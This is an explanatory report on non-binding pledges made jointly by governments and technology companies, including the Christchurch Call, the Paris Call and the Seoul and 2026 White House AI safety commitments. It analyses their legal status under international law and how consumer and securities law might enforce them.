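# Joint Pledges by Governments and Technology Companies: Legal Status, Monitoring and Record

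## What these pledges are and which ones exist

A hybrid pledge is a public, non-binding commitment that governments and companies make together, or that companies make to governments under a text that governments announce. Technology companies have signed many of them since 2018. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook, governments and internet platforms agreed on steps against terrorist content. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety controls at the White House. Oil and mining companies had joined governments in a hybrid pledge in 2000, and private security companies did so about a decade later.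 Both of these pledges have longer records than the technology pledges.

Governments like these texts partly because they are quick. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a research summary on technology governance, finds that states can adopt non-binding texts faster than binding rules and adapt them more easily as the technology changes. Companies and civil society groups can also take part, which is harder in a negotiation between states. More participants are willing to join because breaking a non-binding text carries no built-in penalty. The lack of a penalty is also the main reason to doubt such texts, since a company risks little by signing a promise it may not keep.

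### Treaties, contracts and industry codes

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that international law governs and that binds its parties. Lawyers decide whether a document is a treaty by looking at its wording and what the parties intended, whatever its title, so a government that wants a pledge to stay non-binding has to word it carefully. Hybrid pledges belong to soft law, a wider category of written norms that are meant to guide conduct but create no legal obligation. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, for instance, applies to all 194 of the organisation's member states, as K4DD note. It is non-binding and therefore soft law, but it is not a hybrid pledge because companies do not sign it.

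Under a government contract, the company delivers something, the government pays, and either can go to court if the other defaults. The same promise can appear in a pledge or in a contract. If a company announces at a summit that it will test its models before release, nobody has bought anything, so the host government has no contract to enforce. A defence ministry that writes the same testing duty into a purchase agreement does have a contract it can enforce.

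Unlike joint pledges, industry-only codes are written and adopted by companies without governments. In April 2018, for example, 34 technology firms adopted the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses online. Seven months later France launched the Paris Call, which covered much the same subject but was open to states as well as companies. Government involvement changes the companies' position because the government that announced the pledge can also propose a law if it is disappointed.

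Some pledges, such as the Christchurch Call, grow into multistakeholder initiatives, which are standing schemes in which governments, companies and civil society groups share in making or administering the rules. Such a scheme needs meetings and usually a secretariat, the staff who run it between meetings, keep the list of members and collect reports. Other pledges remain a text with a list of names on a government web page. Those who join a pledge may be called "signatories", "supporters" or "participants", and none of these words by itself implies a legal obligation.

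### Three forms

France and New Zealand founded the Christchurch Call on 15 May 2019, two months after the attack. It has 25 commitments, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, which the two countries' leaders issued five years later. One list of commitments is for governments, which undertake, among other things, to enforce their laws against terrorist content. Another is for online service providers, which undertake to stop people uploading it and to reduce the particular risk of live video. A further list applies to both. Because the duties are listed separately, anyone judging the pledge can check whether a given government did what governments promised without first working out who was responsible.

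The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, dated 12 November 2018, does not divide its aims between governments and companies. In the text on the French Foreign Ministry's website, supporters "affirm our willingness to work together" towards nine aims. These include protecting critical infrastructure and elections from cyberattack, preventing the theft of trade secrets, making digital products more secure, and stopping companies from "hacking back" (breaking into an attacker's systems in retaliation). A university that endorses the Call therefore endorses both defending elections against foreign interference, which is mostly work for states, and securing products throughout their life, which is mostly work for manufacturers. To follow up, supporters agreed to meet again at two conferences in 2019. The document ends with an invitation to support the Call online.

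In the third form, only the companies make promises. On 21 May 2024 the UK Government announced that it and South Korea had secured commitments from 16 AI companies, including some from China and the Middle East. The companies agreed to be open about how they approach the safety of frontier AI and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The two governments convened the companies and announced the result. The list of signatories is on the UK Government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where officials added more organisations in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a copy in a database of AI laws and similar documents, is marked "proposed" and not yet enacted, although the commitments were not draft legislation and took effect as a pledge on the day the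 companies agreed to them.

Two other AI pledges resemble the Seoul one. The Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies in July 2023 and later made a similar agreement with eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced what Fortune (2026) described as voluntary agreements with two core commitments. The companies promised to improve how they measure AI's real-world economic use and to improve the evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

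The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to place. Its duties fall only on companies, so it belongs with Seoul, but it resembles a joint text on the Christchurch model because the president signed it too. "I signed it as president," Trump told reporters, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps for the companies, including setting up internal controls and bringing in an external auditor. The nearest thing to a government undertaking is a remark that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which commits nobody. Trump also called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no fixed legal meaning, which *Trump's AI "constitution"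 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sets beside the accord's light-touch terms. The president's signature adds prestige, and perhaps the risk of political damage if the accord fails, but the four steps give him no duties.

### Pledges and the platforms that collect them

In everyday use all of these are pledges. *The Pledging World Order*, by the legal scholar Melissa Durkee (2023), uses the word in a narrower sense, and the distinction matters for monitoring. Durkee's *The Click-and-Commit World Order* defines a pledge as a commitment that each actor chooses for itself and does not give in exchange for anyone else's. The pledging platform is the framework around it. Whoever runs the platform sets the goal, calls for pledges, gathers them and usually publishes them. Some platforms also set standards that a pledge must meet, or require progress reports. Durkee contrasts this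 system with one in which actors negotiate as a group and commit to a common promise.

Durkee opens with the example of Net Zero Space, an initiative against orbital debris. The Paris Peace Forum, an organisation based in France, acts as its secretariat. Organisations join by email and must announce a concrete action they will take. Amazon's satellite project, for example, pledged to fly its satellites at altitudes from which they can reliably come down, and to use propulsion to bring them down less than a year after their mission ends. Nobody monitors whether participants keep their pledges.

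A treaty can also serve as a platform. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change requires every party to submit a national plan every five years. Each plan is meant to go further than the last, but each state decides what goes into its own plan, including the targets.

The United Nations Global Compact, a scheme with more than 20,000 member companies, is a less clear example. At first its members only endorsed a fixed set of principles and reported on their progress, but the organisers later asked for forward-looking pledges. Durkee nonetheless treats the Compact as a major pledging platform.

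The three forms of hybrid pledge differ mainly in who chose the content, and little in whether they are reciprocal. A platform that signed the Christchurch Call is not excused from its commitments because a government neglected its own, and the Seoul companies did not make their promises conditional on one another. The Christchurch Call and the Seoul commitments are both close to a negotiated common text, and a newcomer either accepts the existing wording or stays out. The Paris Call comes nearest to Durkee's model, since anyone may join without bargaining and the organisers only collect names. But it meets only half of the definition, because supporters endorse nine aims that somebody else wrote. On a strict reading, it is a platform without individual pledges, much like the Global Compact in its first years.

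Under the Seoul commitments, each company also promises to write its own safety framework, a published policy on how it measures severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks pass thresholds the company has set. This resembles the Paris Agreement in that each participant agrees to produce its own plan, but the Seoul commitments are not legally binding. Checking compliance therefore means checking whether a company published a framework and whether it then followed it.

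A clearer example of a pledge in Durkee's sense comes from American education policy. In June 2025 the White House (2025) announced that more than 60 organisations had signed a pledge to support AI education for young people over four years. Signers promised resources from a list that included grants, teaching materials and technical expertise. The items were joined by "and/or", so a firm could keep the pledge by giving only software or only money.

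That freedom makes it easier to join but harder to compare the results. Durkee quotes a critic of the announcements made at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, who called them "collections of apples and pears". The announcements differ so much in their partners, budgets and targets that nobody can add them up. A common text allows all signatories to be judged by the same standard, but it tends to be vague because the wording has to suit the least willing company whose signature the organisers want.

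### The main instruments

Three of the older schemes cover the extractive industries and private security. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights concern the soldiers, police and private guards who protect mines and oil installations. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, countries disclose what companies pay for their oil, gas and minerals and what the state receives. In the Montreux Document, governments set out existing law and good practice on private military and security companies in armed conflict. The companies signed a separate companion text, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers.

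| Instrument | Date | Who signs | Number of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | December 2000 | Governments, oil and mining companies, civil society groups | 2 governments and 7 companies at launch, plus civil society groups |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | Announced 2002; principles agreed 2003 | Countries, which carry out the standard; companies and civil society groups take part | More than 50 countries |
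| Montreux Document | September 2008 | States and international organisations | 17 states at launch; more than 50 since |
| International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers | November 2010 | Private security companies | 58 companies at launch |
| Paris Call | 12 November 2018 | States, companies, civil society groups, local authorities | More than 1,200, about 80 of them states |
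| Christchurch Call | 15 May 2019 | Governments and online service providers | 56 governments and 19 providers in 2024 |
| White House voluntary AI commitments | July 2023 | AI companies | 7 companies at first; 16 after two more rounds |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | AI companies | 16 companies at first; 20 by February 2025 |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 19 February 2026 | AI companies | 11 or 13 companies, depending on the source |
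| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US president and AI companies | The president and 6 companies |

The number of participants is poor evidence of a pledge's strength. More than a thousand organisations could endorse the Paris Call because it required so little of them, whereas a country that joins the transparency initiative takes on years of reporting. The number can also be uncertain. The Asia Group names 11 companies for the New Delhi pledge, while the website NeuronFeed gives a total of 13, and a pledge whose membership is in doubt within a year of its launch is already awkward to monitor. The membership of the 2026 accord is clear. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) still listed the same six companies in December, by then with dates attached to their promises.

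### What has to be settled

Anyone designing a pledge has to begin by establishing whether it binds anyone under international law and whether a company that breaks it might still break domestic law. They then need to know which companies will sign readily and why others will decline. The commitments need wording that an outsider can check, and the scheme needs rules for joining, discipline and leaving.

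After a pledge is signed, somebody has to keep it going and find out what the signatories are doing. Existing schemes do this very differently. The transparency initiative scores its member countries and can suspend them. In private security, assessors certify companies and an association hears complaints. Outside researchers have done much of the tracking of the AI summit commitments, while the White House has taken the lead on the 2026 accord. Good behavior by a signatory doesn't show that the pledge caused it, because the firms that sign may be the ones that were already behaving well. The next decision is whether to turn the pledge into a law or a treaty.

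## Working out whether a pledge binds anyone under international law

People who draft a hybrid pledge usually want it to create no obligations under international law. To judge whether they succeeded, lawyers first look at who made the agreement. Companies cannot make treaties, so a pledge that only companies signed cannot be one. If several governments signed, lawyers must also examine intention and wording, because those governments could have made a treaty with one another in the same document.

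### Who the parties are

Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers only agreements between states, whether in one document or several. A 1986 Vienna convention has similar rules for agreements with international organisations. Neither convention covers companies.

Article 3 of the 1969 Convention, however, preserves whatever legal force an agreement may have between states and "other subjects of international law", meaning bodies other than states that can hold rights and duties under that law. If such a body joins an agreement with several states, the Convention still applies to the states' dealings with each other. Most lawyers do not count companies among these subjects, but the same reasoning suggests that a company's signature does not stop two governments that sign the same text from binding each other. A foreign ministry therefore cannot rely on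 Google's or Microsoft's signature to keep a pledge non-binding.

### Whether they meant to be bound

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has dealt with informal documents several times. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué that nobody had signed or initialled. In it they decided that the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Greece later went to the Court alone and relied on the communiqué as Turkey's consent.

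In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the judges knew of no rule that would prevent a press communiqué from being a binding agreement, so they examined its terms and the circumstances in which the two prime ministers had drawn it up. Turkey had consistently spoken of the two countries going to the Court together. The judges concluded that the prime ministers had not committed themselves to let either country sue the other without a further agreement.

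In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990, which set out when the parties could take a territorial dispute to the Court. Bahrain's minister said afterwards that he had never thought he was making a legally binding agreement. The Court replied that the minutes listed commitments to which both states had consented, and that it didn't need to examine what the minister had privately intended. It judged intention from the text and the circumstances. A minister who signs a list of specific commitments at a summit may therefore be unable to argue later that they were only political.

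Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, surveyed rulings for the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that studies and codifies international law. He concludes that an agreement is a treaty if it creates even a single international obligation. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the International Court of Justice found that even a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty. But a long and detailed text need not be one. The arbitrators in a 2015 case between Mauritius and the United Kingdom readily accepted that states can make very detailed agreements for purely political effect. Drafters can therefore make a pledge's commitments precise enough for an outsider to check without making them law.

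### What the wording signals

Treaty drafters write that the "parties" "shall" do something and that the text "enters into force". Drafters of non-binding texts tend to write that the "participants" "will" do it and that the text "comes into effect". Some foreign ministries keep lists of these paired terms for their staff. "Commit to", which is common in technology pledges, expresses a firm promise in ordinary English but has no settled meaning in treaty practice, so a court would look for other evidence of whether the pledge is binding.

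Governments do not follow these conventions consistently. Several national guidelines that Forteau collected advise officials not to call a non-binding text an "agreement", yet declarations from G20 summits often use the verb "agree". A 2024 memorandum between India and Nigeria on survey cooperation uses the phrase "Have agreed as follows", but its article 9 states that it does not bind the parties under international law.

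A pledge's final clauses are often better evidence of its legal status than its verbs. Provisions on ratification or on settling disputes in court suggest a treaty, as does registration with the United Nations, which the UN Charter requires for treaties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 countries from both sides of the Cold War agreed principles on security and human rights, is the classic example of a deliberately non-binding agreement. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* recounts that leaders signed sixty printed pages and declared "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions". But they also stated that the text was not eligible for registration, which made clear to other governments that they did not regard it as a treaty.

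### What a company's signature does

Britain once argued before the Court that an oil company's contract was also a treaty. In 1933 Iran had granted the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP, a concession to extract oil. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain sued. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession counted as one because it had also settled a dispute between the two governments that Britain had taken to the League of Nations.

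In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It held that the oil concession was only a contract between the Iranian government and a foreign company. Britain was not a party to the contract, which did not regulate relations between Britain and Iran. The same reasoning applies to the Seoul commitments, since a government does not become a party to a text by helping to arrange it.

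A company's signature on a pledge creates no treaty rights between the company and any state. It is still public evidence that the company made the promise, which matters politically and may matter under national law.

*Texaco v. Libya* (1977), an arbitration over Libyan oil, is the usual authority for giving companies a larger role. Libya nationalised the concessions of two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic Oil, in 1973 and 1974. The concession contracts provided for arbitration, but Libya refused to take part. The contracts were governed by the principles that Libyan law shared with international law and, where there were none, by general principles of law. The sole arbitrator, the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy, applied international law to the contracts and ordered Libya to restore the companies' rights. He reasoned that a private company had a limited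 international capacity, which allowed it to invoke the rights it drew from its contract, but he did not call the contracts treaties.

Lawyers disagree about how much this proves. On the wider reading, Dupuy recognised companies as partial subjects of international law. Supporters of this reading can point to the many investment treaties under which companies now bring claims against states in their own name. If a legal person is anyone who holds a right and can enforce it, companies seem to qualify for some purposes.

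On the narrower reading, the result rested entirely on the governing-law clause. Choosing a law for a contract does not change the parties' legal status, just as two firms that choose Swiss law do not become Swiss, and an arbitrator whose authority comes from a contract cannot create a new kind of international person. Critics can also cite *LIAMCO v. Libya*, decided the same year, in which another arbitrator, Sobhi Mahmassani, read the same clause as pointing mainly to Libyan law and awarded compensation instead of ordering the concession returned.

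The narrower reading fits Dupuy's reasoning better, because he tied the companies' capacity closely to their contracts. The choice of reading makes little difference for a hybrid pledge. Even on the wider reading, a company can claim rights only under a contract that has an arbitration clause and a reference to international law, and the technology pledges have neither. *Texaco* was also about a company enforcing its rights against a state, so it offers little help to a government that wants to hold a company to a promise.

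### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

The Commission began work on non-binding agreements in 2023 and appointed its French member, Mathias Forteau, as special rapporteur to prepare the reports and drafts on the topic. A UN funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session, so it debated his second and third reports together in May 2026. The third report reviewed states' comments and the Court's 2025 judgment in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea*, and began to examine the legal effects of such agreements.

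The Commission's Drafting Committee then provisionally adopted five draft conclusions at meetings between 19 and 28 May. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), the full Commission provisionally adopted them on 5 June. They are not law and may still change. Their stated purpose is to provide "elements of clarification" (draft conclusion 1), and they do not affect the procedures that governments already follow when drafting such texts (draft conclusion 2).

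Draft conclusion 3 excludes pledges with companies from the project. It covers written agreements between states, between states and international organisations, or between international organisations, including agreements by government bodies, territorial units and state "agencies or instrumentalities". Fife (2026), who chaired the Drafting Committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that members had considered adding "other entities", an expression found in a UN convention on state immunity. They left it out because readers might take it to include private entities, which were "outside the purview of the current topic".

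The exclusion was also deliberate at earlier stages. Forteau had left out contracts under national law, and he reports little support for covering agreements with non-state actors such as rebel movements. Austria and Ireland favoured covering them, while the Netherlands, Türkiye and Bulgaria expressly opposed it.

The Seoul commitments are therefore outside the project. The project could cover a memorandum between two countries' AI safety institutes, but not one between such an institute and an AI company. The Christchurch Call is harder to classify because governments and companies accepted the same text. The draft has no provision like article 3 of the Vienna Convention to separate out the relations between the states. A lawyer could argue that the governments' promises to each other are an agreement "between States", but the draft does not confirm this.

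It is also unclear whether the draft covers agreements, other than contracts, signed by state-owned companies. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, Oyarzábal (2026) asked his fellow members to clarify this.

Draft conclusions 4 and 5 restate the intention test, under which an agreement is binding only if its participants had a common intention to be bound. If they did not state their intention expressly, a lawyer weighs the available indicators together, case by case. Forteau plans to propose the list of indicators in 2027, so for now drafters have to take them from the case law.

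Members argued most about how much weight an express disclaimer should carry. Under Forteau's version, an express statement was "sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Oyarzábal agreed and opposed weakening it, since he saw no reason to doubt governments that had stated what they meant. Others worried that a disclaimer would let governments freely write binding terms in the rest of the text. The members settled on "normally sufficient". Fife's example of an exception was a disclaimer that other provisions contradict. A clause sending disputes to a court would be one such provision. A text without a disclaimer is not necessarily binding.

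Making only one part of a text binding is risky. Forteau wrote in his third report that a binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, describes two codes of conduct against piracy that their drafters declared non-binding except for a single provision. After ILC members raised these examples, Forteau promised to address them in the commentary. Governments that want one enforceable duty, such as sharing evidence, would do better to put it in a separate treaty.

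### What a non-binding text can still do between states

Under draft conclusion 3, a non-binding agreement creates no rights or obligations "as such". This wording leaves room for indirect effects, which the Commission will take up at later sessions. Santalova reports that some members found it paradoxical that a non-binding agreement could have legal effects, while others replied that such texts do not exist in a legal vacuum. After hearing states debate the subject, Oyarzábal conceded that non-binding agreements can have effects. He wants the Commission to describe these only in general terms and is reluctant to see it borrow treaty rules on amendment or termination, which could blur the line between binding and non-binding agreements.

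A pledge's least controversial legal effect is on how treaties are interpreted. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of what the parties later agree about a treaty's meaning and how they apply it. Members of the Drafting Committee pointed out that such an agreement need not be binding. If every party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime endorsed a pledge that defined one of the Convention's terms, a court could use that definition. The Paris Call could not be used this way because it commends the Convention as a useful tool without interpreting any of its terms, and not every party to the Convention has endorsed the Call.

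Pledges can also be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and regard as obligatory. Supporters of the Paris Call reaffirm that international law applies to states' use of information technology. This is some evidence of what the states that endorsed it believe the law to be. The endorsements of several hundred companies do not directly add to that evidence, since only the practice of states, and sometimes of international organisations, creates customary law.

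Estoppel is a more doubtful argument, and Santalova found Commission members wary of it. It prevents a state from going back on a clear statement that another state has relied on to its detriment. Bolivia tried this argument in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), after decades of notes, declarations and communiqués in which Chile had discussed giving it a route to the sea. The Court found neither a binding agreement nor an estoppel. To succeed with a technology pledge, a government would have to show, for example, that it had closed its own monitoring unit because another government had clearly promised to supply the same information. The loose promises in most pledges would rarely support such a claim.

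The principle of good faith does not by itself make a pledge binding. The International Court of Justice held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith governs how states perform their obligations but does not create an obligation where none exists. A government that ignores a non-binding pledge has therefore not broken international law merely by doing so.

### Promises by one state, and by one company

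A state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. While Australia and New Zealand were suing France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that France would hold no more atmospheric tests once that year's series ended. The International Court of Justice held in the *Nuclear Tests* judgments (1974) that these statements bound France.

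The judges added that they would read such statements narrowly when a state limits its own freedom. In 2006 the International Law Commission said that a binding declaration must be clear and specific and must come from someone with authority to bind the state, such as a head of state or foreign minister. *Burkina Faso/Mali* (1986) narrows the rule further. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges declined to treat the remark as binding, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement. Governments that have met and chosen a non-binding text are in a similar position.

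President Trump's signature on the 2026 White House accord also does not bind the United States. A president can bind the country by declaration, but the accord contains no promise by the government.

The *Nuclear Tests* rule does not apply to companies, because it rests on a state's power to take on duties under international law by its own will. Companies have no such power, and a chief executive has no equivalent of a foreign minister's authority to bind a state. The International Court of Justice also could not hear a case against a company, since only states can be parties before it. If an AI developer announces at a summit that it will not release a dangerous model, national law decides whether the announcement has legal consequences.

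The company's promise does not bind its home country either, because international law attributes a private firm's conduct to a state only in special circumstances, such as when the firm acts on the state's instructions.

### Running the test on three pledges

In the Christchurch Call, governments commit to ensure effective enforcement of their laws against terrorist content. States made this promise to other states, among others, so it passes the first step. The wording is fairly specific, and "commit to" is strong enough to leave some doubt about the promise's status after *Qatar v. Bahrain*. But the drafters described the commitments as "collective, voluntary" and included no procedure for ratification or for settling disputes, so the governments' part is not a treaty. "Voluntary" is a weaker disclaimer than it looks, since states also enter treaties voluntarily. A sentence stating that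 the Call creates no obligations under international law would have been clearer. The providers' promise to take specific measures against the uploading of such content fails at the first step, regardless of its wording, because the providers are not states.

The Paris Call is easier to assess. Its supporters include states, but they affirm only a "willingness to work together", and any city or university can endorse the same words, so no reader could reasonably find an intention to be bound. Its statement that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace is different, because the Charter binds its member states whether or not they endorsed the Call.

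The Seoul commitments have the strongest language of the three. The organisations "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and in a 2007 case about the Genocide Convention the Court read that verb as accepting an obligation. They also commit, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Between states, such wording would have to be weighed carefully against the rest of the document, which describes the commitments as voluntary. Here it cannot make a treaty, because the promises come from companies and similar organisations and neither host government signed as a party. One signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and might count as a state instrumentality under the Commission's draft. Even then, the text contains no agreement between it and another state or an international organisation.

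## When breaking a pledge can break domestic law

A company that breaks a non-binding pledge may still break domestic law, because laws against deception apply to what it tells customers or investors. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, people who bought its product or its shares may have a legal claim.

### Consumer law in the United States

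Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. According to FTC guidance on advertising, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning important to their decision to buy or use the product. The FTC's policy statement on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among its examples, so a broken promise can be deceptive, just as a false description can.

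Four days after the Biden administration announced technology companies' AI commitments in July 2023, a law firm's analysis, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. Executives had publicly accepted the commitments, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had published or explained them on their own websites. At least two promises seemed specific enough to enforce immediately: to test models internally and externally for listed risks, and to report their capabilities and limitations publicly. The companies hedged other promises with words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". But the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so hedges that only a lawyer would notice give limited protection.

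The closest precedents are the FTC's cases over Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they publicly declared that they followed certain principles. Officials designed the programmes and companies chose whether to join, much as with a hybrid pledge. In 2014 the FTC settled with 14 companies that had made false claims about Safe Harbor. Many defendants in such cases had let their membership lapse but still advertised it, which is far easier to prove than a failure to test an AI model properly.

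In 2012, the FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had not followed an advertising industry code that it claimed to follow. Google paid $22.5 million to settle. The agency could demand a penalty because Google was already subject to an FTC order. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it.

Materiality may be the hardest thing to prove about a summit pledge. A bank that buys AI agents to handle its records may care whether the developer kept its safety promises, but many people who use a chatbot for recipes have never heard of the Seoul commitments. The FTC has warned companies that sell access to their models to keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. It is unclear whether this covers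 promises that a company made only to governments.

The International Center for Law & Economics has raised a similar objection to another use of section 5. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company that secretly distorts its systems' answers for ideological ends might be deceiving consumers. The center replied that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise, and doubted that the major AI providers had made one that would support such a case.

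### Consumer law in Europe

Under article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a business may mislead consumers by failing to keep a commitment in a voluntary code of conduct it has agreed to follow. The commitment must be verifiable and firm rather than aspirational. The business must have indicated in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

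The Seoul commitments could plausibly count as a code, which the directive defines as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, for businesses that undertake to be bound by it in a particular sector or practice. A company could not avoid this definition by calling the text voluntary, since the definition covers only rules that the law does not impose. It could argue that it never undertook to be bound, but the Seoul text uses the word "undertake", which would weaken that argument.

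The promises to publish a safety framework and to withhold a model whose risks remain too high are both firm. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders would struggle to verify that it has kept the second promise, because the company sets the risk threshold and holds most of the evidence.

Whether article 6(2)(b) applies would often depend on whether the company had advertised its pledge. Companies sometimes advertise that they have signed a well-known code (Chiari 2017), but an AI developer that mentioned its pledge only in a letter to a minister would not be covered. The directive also excludes communications aimed at investors, such as annual reports. It covers only sales to consumers, so a company that buys AI software for its staff would need another remedy.

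Two other provisions can apply even if the trader has not broken a code. Article 6(1) covers deception about "the extent of the trader's commitments", which could include exaggerating what a pledge requires. An annex to the European Union directive bans some practices without requiring proof that they affect consumers' choices. These include falsely claiming to have signed a code and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed one.

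Enforcement could be easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. A court or regulator can order a company to stop without proof of loss, intention or negligence. It can also require the company to produce evidence for its factual claims, and treat those claims as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. That would help with AI safety claims, which outsiders often cannot test. Britain has kept a similar rule on codes of conduct since leaving the EU.

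### How far *Kasky v. Nike* went

*Kasky v. Nike, Inc.*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2002, is the best-known American attempt to hold a company to its public statements about its own conduct. In 1993 Nike accepted responsibility for its subcontractors' compliance with local labour laws. After journalists reported low pay and abuse at Asian factories, Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and that factories obeyed safety laws. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these statements were false.

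Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, which the US Constitution strongly protects even when a speaker makes some mistakes. False commercial speech has no such protection. The lower courts agreed with Nike and dismissed the case, but the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content, and treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike sold shoes, the universities bought them, and the statements described Nike's own operations in order to promote sales. Under the ruling, Nike could still argue about globalisation but had to describe its factories truthfully.

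No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The California judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true because the case was at a preliminary stage. The US Supreme Court heard an appeal but declined to rule, and the parties settled in September 2003. The settlement provided $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association (2003), a factory-monitoring body in which Nike took part. Nike also decided not to publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Nike settles controversial First Amendment case*, 2003).

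Kasky v. Nike is only partly useful as a precedent for suing over a broken pledge. It supports the view that a company's statements about its own conduct can be commercial speech even outside an advertisement. But Nike had described present conditions, whereas a pledge concerns future behaviour. Kasky also sued without claiming any personal loss. California voters ended such suits in 2004 by limiting private suits to people who have lost money or property, though state attorneys general can still sue on the public's behalf.

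### Complaints against AI companies in 2026

No case or complaint on the public record from 2025 or 2026 appears to rest on an AI company's breach of a government-announced pledge. The nearest examples concern what companies told users about their products. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI of deceptive marketing, citing the company's statement that safety was "core to our mission" and advertisements that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.

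Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Such an order would be stricter than most voluntary pledges, yet the state is relying on a consumer protection statute and a children's privacy law.

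The FTC, whose chairman also co-chairs the president's AI task force, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), describes demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents and safeguards. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agency had confirmed its investigation on 30 September, a day after the White House accord, without disclosing whether it was preparing a deception case. The agency could instead allege unfairness, which does not require a broken promise but does require it to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

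### What investors can sue over

In the United States, shareholders who lose money can sue under Rule 10b-5, which prohibits misleading statements about material facts. They must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Courts dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

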